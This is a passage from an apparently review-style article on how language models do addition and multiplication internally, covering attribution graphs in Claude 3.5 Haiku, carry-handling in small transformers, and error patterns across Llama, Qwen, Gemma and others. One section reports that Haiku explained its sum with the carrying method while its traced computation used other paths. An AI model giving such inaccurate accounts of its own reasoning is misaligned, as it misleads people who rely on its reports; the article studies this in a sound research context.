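| OLMo 2 1B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 41.2% |
| Llama 3 1B | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0% |

The percentages need to be compared with how often misread numbers appear in all the sums. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the only misread number in the range tested was 4, which appears in about 0.4 percent of the possible sums but in 4.6 percent of the wrong ones. Poorly represented numbers seem to cause extra mistakes, but they account for few of the Llamas' errors. The share of errors involving misread numbers doesn't fall steadily with size in either family, although the larger models make fewer mistakes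 overall.

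## Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic has gone beyond embeddings and traced the calculation itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its production models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and applies it to 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the same components in other kinds of text.

### A more readable copy of the model

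A single neuron in a language model often fires for several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of Haiku's MLPs. The transcoder has far more units than the MLPs, but only a few are active at a time. The researchers call these units features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

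Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which is only a rough copy of the original. For Haiku, the error in reproducing the MLP outputs is 21.7 percent. The researchers report next-token agreement for a different model, 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for 18L to predict.

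When the researchers study one prompt, they correct the copy by adding back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes", and reusing the attention patterns from Haiku's own run. The corrected copy then gives exactly Haiku's output for that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy. It shows the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible answers, with arrows for their effects on each other. The strength of an arrow from feature A to feature B is

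effect = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

None of these percentages measures how much of Haiku's addition remains unexplained. The graph doesn't show where the error nodes come from, and because the attention patterns are fixed, it shows what the heads copy to the "=" position but not why. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these successful cases, which include addition, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

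### 36 + 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its activity at the "=" token for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. This was more reliable than looking at ordinary text. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues had thought that one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

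The graph has two main kinds of path, which run in parallel:

| Step | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | ends in 6, ends in 9 | near 30, near 59 |
| Prepare to add | add a number ending in 9 | add a number near 57 |
| Combine a pair | ends in 6 + ends in 9 | near 36 + near 60 |
| Describe the sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

A later feature, for sums ending in 95, combines the results. The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but the error doesn't matter because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The path that estimates the sum's size also splits into a rough path and a somewhat more precise one.

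This differs from column addition because the researchers' simplified graph has no feature for a carried one. The size estimate has to account for the carry instead, so it needs more than the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can give anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Treating the numbers as near 36 and near 60 is precise enough to choose 95 over 85.

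Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the third row lookup table features, because each acts like an entry in an addition table. They argue that the model needs this step because of how a feature works. A feature adds up fixed contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However,

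total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If both totals on the left are high enough, at least one on the right must be too. A feature for a single pair avoids this problem, and a later feature can collect all the pairs with the same sum.

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so the researchers also examined the direct connections between features across two-digit addition problems. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features that favour answers ending in 5 receive input from the table entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

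### Suppressing parts of the calculation

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. They set a group of features to the negative of its normal activity and recorded what happened to later features and to the answer:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Ends in 6 | answer becomes 98 |
| Ends in 9 | answer becomes 91 |
| Near 30 or near 59 | later size features weaken, last-digit features do not |
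| Table entry for 6 + 9 | answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | answer spreads over a wider range |

Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the later last-digit features but left most of the size features intact, including the one for sums near 92. This is good evidence that the last-digit and size paths are largely separate.

The new answers are harder to interpret. The 98 looks as if the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers. The 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because column addition would give the same answer for 39 + 59. Suppressing the last-digit features hardly changed the size features, which is better evidence against carrying.

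These interventions are stronger than an ordinary ablation. The researchers often needed the extra strength to change an answer, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The results therefore show that the features can change the answer, but not how much of Haiku's accuracy depends on them.

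The transcoder may also misrepresent the order of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of short, separate paths that gave the same output, and the usual training penalty for having too many active features encouraged this. The paper also found preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. Addition paths that look parallel in the graph could therefore depend on each other in Haiku. The interventions make this less likely for the last digit and the size, but they don't test every step within each path.

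### Addition in tables and citations

The table entry for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found these examples:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period starts at minute 6, and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicts that this one ends at minute 45.
- In a financial table, costs rise by roughly $9,000 per row, and the model has to continue from $26,880. The next cost is $35,820.
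- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36.

To test the citation example, the researchers replaced the table entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The graph for this prompt contained five features recognisable from ordinary sums, along with others for journals founded around 1960 or in a year ending in 0. So the model uses at least part of the same circuit, but the graph doesn't show how the model determines that it should add, or which numbers to add.

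Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the paths that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27.

### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

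Haiku might have used a different method in conversation than in the bare prompt, so the researchers made a graph for this answer too. It contained the same features. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the explanation includes carrying a 1, while the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum instead. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a weak carrying step, although its features already provide another way to get the tens digit.

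Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model is trained. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do the calculation separately. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the calculation, so asking a model how it adds is not a reliable way to find out.

### The smaller research model

Ameisen and colleagues briefly compared addition in Haiku and 18L. They found similar families of features in both models, but those in 18L were less precise. They say this may explain why 18L answered 98.6 percent of the sums correctly while Haiku answered all of them. 18L also did much better when the prompt began with "calc:", a prefix Haiku did not need.

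Haiku, the more capable model, seems to extend 18L's mechanism, using the same types of feature in a more exact form. Few other studies have one team tracing addition in two models of different capability with the same method. However, the researchers compared plots of the features and did not measure their precision. Their largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, a third as many as Haiku's, and they note elsewhere that larger transcoders tend to produce more specific features. Some of the extra precision could therefore come from the larger transcoder. The models' training also differs, because Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku as an assistant and trained 18L only on general text.

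Lindsey and colleagues also say that the reuse of addition features "appears to have emerged with model scale". Their examples all come from Haiku, so they don't show that smaller models lack this ability. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and questions about months. The paper does measure an effect of model size on features shared between languages, but that result doesn't bear directly on arithmetic.

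In 2026, Anthropic used attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of a newer production model, Claude Opus 4.6. To learn whether newer models add the way Haiku does, researchers would need to trace the same sums in them and repeat the interventions.

### Circles, heuristics and table entries

Haiku's separate paths for size and last digit resemble the helix in GPT-J, which also represents size and remainders separately. Many of Haiku's features depend on a number's size, its last digit or its last two digits, and a few depend on remainders after division by 2, 5, 25 or 50. Ameisen and colleagues describe the features they found as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

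The step that combines the numbers looks different, though. Adding angles is one procedure that works for every pair of digits, while a complete addition table needs a separate entry for each of 55 pairs, even if the order of the digits doesn't matter. The two accounts could still be compatible if a model represented its input numbers on circles and used table entries to find the position of the sum, which remains possible for GPT-J. Ameisen and colleagues did not establish what kind of representation underlies Haiku's features.

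Haiku's mechanism matches the bag of heuristics more closely. Some of its features respond to one input number and others to the result, as heuristic neurons do. Haiku also has features for answers that start with 9 or 95, which resemble the digit-pattern heuristics in Llama 3 8B and don't fit a description in terms of waves. Haiku's graph also shows that the last digit comes from table entries, a source Nikankin and colleagues did not trace. The heuristics build on each other in a definite order, so Ameisen and colleagues call the mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics".

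The table entries are the hardest part to compare across models. They are needed because of a limit that applies to every transcoder feature but not to a gated neuron, which can multiply two readings. If one reading is positive only for sums above 4 and the other only for sums below 6, their product is positive only when the sum is 5. A transcoder trained on Llama would probably show table entries anyway, because its features could not represent that multiplication in one step. Finding such entries in another model would therefore not be enough to show that it adds as Haiku does.

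## Longer numbers and multiplication

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. For numbers with five or ten digits, those two pieces of information no longer determine the sum. The model also has to write the answer over several tokens, starting with the leftmost digits.

### The carry problem

Adding on paper starts at the right. In 4,996 + 5,007, the units add to 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens are 9 + 0 plus the carried 1, which makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The same happens in the hundreds and thousands, and the answer is 10,003. If the second number were 5,003, nothing would carry and the answer would be 9,999. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the inputs, but a language model has to write that digit first.

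If each digit is a token, a model adding 4996 and 5007 writes the answer, 10003, in five steps and needs the whole chain of carries at the first step. Longer tokens mean fewer steps but can misalign the columns. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, which groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 4996 into 499 and 6, 5007 into 500 and 7, and 10003 into 100 and 03. The model can't get the 100 just by adding 499 and 500, because the inputs' first tokens end at the tens digit and the answer's first token ends at the hundreds digit.

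### Small transformers that carry

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer network on five-digit sums, with one token per digit. To produce a middle digit of the answer, the network's three attention heads each read one of three neighbouring columns. One head adds the digits in the current column and drops any carry. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9, and the third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. Quirke and Barez think the MLP then looks up the answer digit from the 60 possible combinations, though they did not test this.

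The network can carry a 1 through one column whose digits sum to 9, as in 45 + 55, but not through two, as in 445 + 555. Its rule for middle digits would give 9,003 for 4,996 + 5,007 instead of 10,003, because the carry reaches the hundreds but not the thousands.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, solved this with two or three layers and more training examples with long chains of carries. Of their 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems, with numbers of up to 13 digits. The accurate networks sort each column into three classes: it carries (10 or more), it does not carry (8 or less), or it is uncertain (exactly 9). They combine two neighbouring columns with a simple rule:

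combined carry = the right column's class if the left one is uncertain, otherwise the left column's class

For 4,996 + 5,007, this gives:

| Column | Sum | Class | Carry from the right | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 4 + 5 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 0 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 6 + 7 = 13 | carries | none | 3 |

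Working from the left, the network processes three uncertain columns and then one that carries, so all four carry and the answer starts with 1. The units column is never uncertain, because no carry comes in from its right.

An automated search found the parts of this procedure in all 27 accurate networks that could add. When the researchers kept 48 of the 152 components in one five-digit network and fixed the rest at their averages, the network retained 94 percent of its accuracy. Keeping a random set of 48 components retained none. The head that did each job varied between networks, and networks for longer numbers had more redundant components, but the procedure was the same. The later networks still add each column without its carry, as the one-layer network did, but they also have a way to resolve the uncertain columns.

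Depth and training data mattered more than width. Adding a second layer to the one-layer network reduced its errors, but giving it four or five heads did not. The researchers also altered 60 percent of the training examples to include difficult cases, because the longest chains of carries occur in only about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit sums. Ordinary text is not enriched with difficult cases in this way, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models use the same procedure.

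### Looking one column ahead

Models trained on general text seem to handle carries less thoroughly. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that these models use only the next column to the right to determine a carry. They carry if that column adds up to 10 or more, don't carry if it adds up to 8 or less, and guess if it adds up to 9. On 4,996 + 5,007, a model following this rule would have to guess the first digit.

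Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write numbers one digit at a time. On sums of two three-digit numbers, both models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry a 1 into the hundreds. They often got the first digit wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, as in 246 + 155 and 256 + 142. Just before the models wrote the first digit, probes correctly identified the last digit of the answer less than 24 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

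Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to the measured 97.1 percent for Gemma and 94.6 percent for Mistral. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the rule should be right only about 95 percent of the time. Gemma does slightly better, so it probably makes some use of the units digits.

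Llama 3 8B writes three-digit answers as one token, so the researchers tested it on six-digit sums, whose answers need two. In 111,382 + 111,634, the carry into the thousands starts in the tens, two columns away. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. Llama can evidently compute three digits together within a token, but it uses only the first digit of the next token to determine the carry.

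The problem gets worse when more numbers are summed, because carries can be larger and more column sums leave the next carry uncertain. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave this uncertainty. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts for sums of up to 11 numbers. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models, such as Llama 3 70B, look further ahead.

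### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a smoother account. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and propose that the model estimates how close the columns to the right come to producing a carry. They call the exact value of this quantity the carry potential:

carry potential = (first column to the right) / 10 + (second column) / 100 + (third column) / 1,000 + ...

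Each column's value here is the sum of its digits, and rounding the potential down to a whole number gives the correct carry. For the first digit of 4,996 + 5,007, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0013 = 1.0003, so the carry is 1. If the second number were 5,003, the potential would be 0.9999 and the carry would be 0.

The model's estimate is noisy. When the potential is near 1.5, the noise makes no difference, but near a whole number it can push the estimate across the boundary and make the digit wrong by one. Wen and colleagues found that 93 percent of the errors at the position they studied most closely were off by one, and that errors at all positions clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. The best fit gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.05, far too large to distinguish 1.0003 from 0.9999. The standard deviation rose to 0.12 with four numbers and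 0.25 with five.

They also pushed the last layer's vector in the direction of a higher carry, which raised the digit by one. In the examples they report, a smaller push was enough when the carry potential was near a boundary. In another experiment, they corrected the model's digits using one probe for the column sum and another for the carry potential. Accuracy was 96.0 percent of digits when they replaced the carry probe's reading with the true carry, but only 90.5 percent when they replaced the sum probe's reading with the true column sum. The carry is therefore the weaker part of the calculation, although they did not trace the components that estimate it.

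The same error pattern appeared in a larger Qwen model and in Google's Gemma 3 4B:

| Model | Length of the three numbers | Digits correct | Whole answers correct | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 digits | 86.3% | 28.1% | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 digits | 72.9% | 31.7% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 digits | 93.3% | 56.3% | 0.05 |

Qwen3-8B made fewer mistakes than Qwen3-4B on longer numbers, but they were the same kind of mistake. This is consistent with the larger model using the same method more precisely, though two model sizes are limited evidence.

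An exact procedure might even develop from a noisy one. Wen and colleagues examined the small addition networks from the study by Quirke, Neo and Barez. An undertrained network showed the same clustering of errors, but in a fully trained one, the vectors for different digits had separated into distinct groups.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Errors near the boundary also occur in much more capable models. Bie and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Some were reasoning models, which may have worked through steps before answering, so the results are not strictly comparable with the others here. Even so, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

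Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 percent of the errors by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent by GPT-5. One was a wrong carry from a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. These columns put the carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1, just where the noisy estimate should fail. Unlike GPT-J's errors of 10 on short sums, these mistakes are clearly tied to carrying. The models also seemed to make them almost independently at each such column. If the chance of a mistake is p and there are n of these columns, the chance of a correct answer is

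(1 − p)ⁿ

A 75-digit sum has about 15 of them, so with a 2 percent chance of a mistake at each, only 74 percent of the answers would be right.

In the other kind of mistake, the model lined up the numbers wrongly, as if one of them had extra zeros at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no token was shorter than the rest. A model could add each column well and still make this mistake, because it comes from choosing the wrong digits to add.

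### Why multiplication is harder

Even very large models are much less accurate at multiplication than at addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* compares the two operations in a 2025 test that counts an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek v3.1 scored 74.6 percent on addition and 20.2 percent on multiplication, and Qwen3 235B scored 64.4 and 18.2 percent.

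In addition, each column has one pair of digits. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit is

(a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀ + carry) mod 10

where a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens, and so on. The carry depends on six more products from the columns to the right, so this one digit depends on ten products.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks on this task. The networks wrote the units first, so they did not have to anticipate carries. A two-layer network still got only about 1 percent of the answers right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network got about 81 percent of the individual digits right. It learned the units, tens and hundreds digits and the leading digit, but never the four in between.

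The two-layer design was still large enough to learn the task. When the researchers included the intermediate steps in the training text and gradually removed them, the network answered every test problem correctly without writing any steps. Another version, trained to predict each column's running total as well as the answer, reached 99 percent accuracy. Both successful networks used first-layer heads to pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions, where the second layer could retrieve it. The network trained on gradually shortened steps also represented digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, while the failed network showed no obvious pattern.

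So the failure came from how the network learned rather than from a lack of parameters. Size or prior training may still help, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 percent accuracy. The format of the problem matters too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single line, and reports that 321 parameters are enough if the products are laid out in a grid. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer learned to represent the carry explicitly when the training format put a space before each digit of the answer.

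### Errors in multiplication

If pre-trained models multiplied by adding up products with a noisy carry, their errors should cluster near whole-number carry potentials, as in addition. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on 16,991 problems, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. The noise model fitted Qwen3.5-2B's results on two-digit numbers worse than a flat line did.

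They found a different pattern in the tens digit. When Qwen3.5-2B got this digit wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance:

| Model | Answers correct | Wrong tens digits correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
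| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The Qwen models may keep a period-2 wave when they lose the information about the exact digit. This would explain their results, but Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models, so it remains a guess. In the two highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one instead, which suggests that carrying still causes mistakes there. The larger of the two Qwen3.5 models shows the pattern more strongly but is less accurate.

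According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Qwen2.5 made 2,360 multiplication errors at 1.5 billion parameters and 141 at 72 billion, while the share that the paper classes as structured rose from 78 to 90 percent. Structured errors became about 14 times rarer and the others about 37 times rarer, so the larger model mostly makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. Carries reduced accuracy relatively more in larger models, while small models did better on problems that are common in text. This fits the paper's view that small models rely more on memory.

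## What the cases share and where they differ

Research on how networks add covers about a dozen cases, which differ in model, task and method. In the table, a causal test is "strong" if researchers altered or removed the proposed mechanism and the answers changed as predicted.

| Model | Parameters | Task | Finding | Causal test | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | 512 MLP neurons | addition mod 113 | waves displace memorised pairs | strong | replacement, during training |
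| GPT-2 XL, trained on sums | 1.5 billion | sums, numbers up to 260 | slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders | strong | neither |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | sums, 0–99 | helices for both numbers and their sum | strong for the helices, weak for adding angles | neither |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 23,000 onwards | 6.9 billion | four operations, 0–300 | heuristic neurons throughout | strong, on solved problems | extension, during training |
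| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 8 and 70 billion | four operations, 0–300 | heuristic neurons in both | strong, on solved problems | extension |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | sums, 1–100; dates and times | 28 neurons write the sum onto circles | strong, for one layer | neither |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | sums below 500 | waves in the embeddings up to 13B, few at 32B | none | extension up to 13B, unclear at 32B |
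| GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 | 124 million to 671 billion | single numbers, no sums | same basic remainders in all, more in DeepSeek-V3 | none | extension of input features |
| 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public | sums, 0–99 | separate paths for size and last digit | moderate, in Haiku only | extension |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B | 4 and 8 billion | three numbers of 10 or 12 digits | noisy estimate of the carry | moderate, in 4B only | extension |
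| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | multiplication | more structured errors in larger models | none | replacement, from errors alone |

The only replacement with a strong causal test happened inside one small network during training. In the rows that point to extension, researchers found similar features, neurons or errors in two models or at two stages of training, but never tested every step of the calculation in both.

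### Helix or heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition as one procedure, while Nikankin and colleagues describe it as many separate rules. Both teams studied GPT-J, so they may be describing the same parts of the model in different terms.

The two studies' results point to the same layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and Nikankin and colleagues could first read the answer with a probe at layer 17. Both teams also found that a small share of the neurons does most of the computation.

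They measured these neurons at different points, however. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each neuron's input, before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues recorded how strongly the neuron fires afterwards. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 circle for a sum s:

input = cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9

For a sum of 85, the cosine is 1 and the input is 0.1. For 84 or 86, the cosine is 0.81 and the input is −0.09, and for sums ending in any other digit, both are lower. If the nonlinear function sets negative inputs to zero, the neuron fires only when the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method would show a wave of period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues' method would show a digit-pattern heuristic.

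The names of the heuristics make this overlap harder to see. Nikankin and colleagues classify remainders after division by 10 or 100 as digit patterns, but most other remainders as a separate type. A neuron that reads a circle of period 5 and one that reads a circle of period 10 would therefore fall into different categories, although they work the same way.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives the best direct evidence that one neuron can fit both the heuristic and the wave descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 8409 responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seventeen hours after 16:00" and "seven months after June". It detects a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 7 under the heuristic account, while under the wave account it belongs to the period-10 group and its output moves the vector along the period-10 circle. The other 27 neurons in the addition module also fit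 both descriptions.

Nikankin and colleagues had already answered part of this argument. The helix paper had not yet appeared, so they were replying to Zhou and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL when they called Fourier features "only a partial view". In the same passage, they say that some heuristics rely on Fourier features and that other kinds of feature are also involved. So their objection is that Fourier features leave something out, and whether it holds depends on the neurons that these features describe badly.

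Neurons for narrow ranges are the clearest example. In GPT-J's helix formula, every wave has a period that divides 100, so adding 100 to one of the numbers changes only the straight-line part. If N(a, b) is a neuron's input for a + b, then

N(a − 100, b) + N(a + 100, b) = 2 × N(a, b)

Suppose a plain neuron should fire only for sums from 150 to 180. Its input must be high for 110 + 55 = 165, but by this equation it must be at least as high for at least one of 10 + 55 = 65 and 210 + 55 = 265. The formula therefore can't produce a neuron that fires only in a narrow range in the middle of the scale.

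That rules out this helix as a full account of sums in the hundreds, but not lines and circles in general. A longer wave would solve the problem, and many late neurons in GPT-J produce one with a period of 200. The narrow-range neuron in Nikankin and colleagues' paper is from Llama 3 8B, where a gated neuron could also pick out the range by multiplying two readings.

The formula has terms for a, b and a + b but none for a − b, so it does not directly describe a neuron that fires when the two numbers are equal. This is less of a problem for subtraction, where equal numbers always give 0 and a neuron could detect them from the answer. With addition, equal numbers can give any even answer, so it is harder to explain these neurons as responding to the sum.

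Some remainder heuristics are a third difficulty. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B for answers divisible by 8. *Arithmetic in the Wild* probed every period up to 150 for sums in Llama 3.1 8B and found no circle with a period of 8. Fu and colleagues could only partly recover remainders mod 8 from Llama 3 8B's number embeddings. A neuron for answers divisible by 8 might combine several waves or respond to particular memorised answers.

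Kantamneni and Tegmark's wave formulas recovered about three-quarters of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. To test the two views against each other, researchers could label these neurons by heuristic type and replace one type at a time with the formulas. If the missing quarter came mainly from the neurons for narrow ranges and equal numbers, those neurons would be doing something that the helix leaves out. If every type lost a little, the formulas would probably just be imprecise.

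Researchers could also change only the helix for the sum, for example from 85 to 95, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the heuristic neurons use the helix, those for numbers in the eighties should stop firing and those for numbers in the nineties should start. If the neurons continued to respond as they did for 85, they would have to be using other information.

The evidence so far favours a single mechanism for the last digit, in which waves are the representation and heuristic neurons read and write it. The case is weaker for the size of the answer, where range neurons matter most and the helix formula is least complete. Neither account establishes how the model combines two last digits, which it could do by adding angles or by using something like Haiku's table entries.

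### Differences other than size

GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B are similar in size, so size can't explain why the helix of the sum fits Llama less well. The cause could be Llama's gated MLP, its training data, its tokenizer or the different prompt Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it, but the comparison can't distinguish between these.

Llama 3 8B and 70B are a much better pair for studying the effect of size, since they share a tokenizer and a type of MLP. But both answer 97 percent of the additions correctly, so comparing them can show whether a larger model uses similar neurons for a task that both can do. It can't show what changes when a model gets better at addition. Multiplication would be more informative because the 70B model is clearly more accurate at it, though the circuit is harder to isolate. Longer sums might also work if the 70B model is better at them.

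The same model can also look very different from one study to the next:

| Study | GPT-J's accuracy at addition | Numbers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 80.5% | 0–99 | instruction to output only a number |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | 55.9% | up to 100 | bare sum |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 23% | 0–300 | bare sum |

Removing the instruction seems to lower accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and using larger numbers by about 33 more. Only about 11 percent of the pairs that Nikankin and colleagues could draw for GPT-J have both numbers below 100, the range in which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix. GPT-J also represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones. The two teams may therefore disagree partly because they studied different sums.

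Both teams then ran their patching experiments only on problems that the model answers correctly. This reduces noise, because a wrong answer may not involve any arithmetic, but it can hide a mechanism that often fails. Suppose a model recalls 20 of 100 sums and tries to calculate the other 80, but gets only 10 of those right. Two-thirds of the correct answers would come from recall, so a circuit based on them would mostly show recall, even though the model tries to calculate far more often. This is a serious concern for GPT-J in the larger range, where the filter removes 77 percent of the sums, but a minor one for the Llama 3 models, where it removes only 3 percent.

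Wrong answers can also be useful evidence. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama had computed the correct sum in many of the cases where it gave the wrong month, which an analysis restricted to correct answers would have missed.

Chance also affects what a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starts, and only one learned to solve unseen sums. Researchers have usually studied a single training run of each large model, so they can't tell whether GPT-J would have the same helix if it were retrained from a different random start, or whether two models differ more than two training runs of the same model would.

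### From one model to another

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify assuming that a mechanism found in one model exists in another. He distinguishes five ways in which the mechanisms of two models can match. Applied to addition, they give a mixed picture:

| Type of match | What it means | Evidence for addition |
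|---|---|---|
| Functional | the parts do the same job | a few heads copy the numbers to "=" in GPT-J and Llama |
| Positional | the parts are at a similar depth | a probe first reads the answer 44% of the way through Pythia-6.9B, 49% through Llama 3 70B, 50% through Llama 3 8B and 61% through GPT-J |
| Developmental | the parts appear at a similar point in training | detailed evidence for Pythia-6.9B only |
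| Relational | the parts connect in the same way | in all four of these models, heads bring the numbers together and later MLPs produce the answer |
| Configurational | the internal geometry is similar | circles in many models, but Gemma 4 12B hardly relies on them |

Trott regards a functional match as the minimum for calling two mechanisms alike, and the other four types of match as further evidence. A match of one type does not guarantee the others. He tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine versions of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions of each model had the same design and training text but started from different random weights.

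The heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all four model sizes. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Their location was much less consistent. Even among the 14-million-parameter copies, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and attended more strongly to the previous token.

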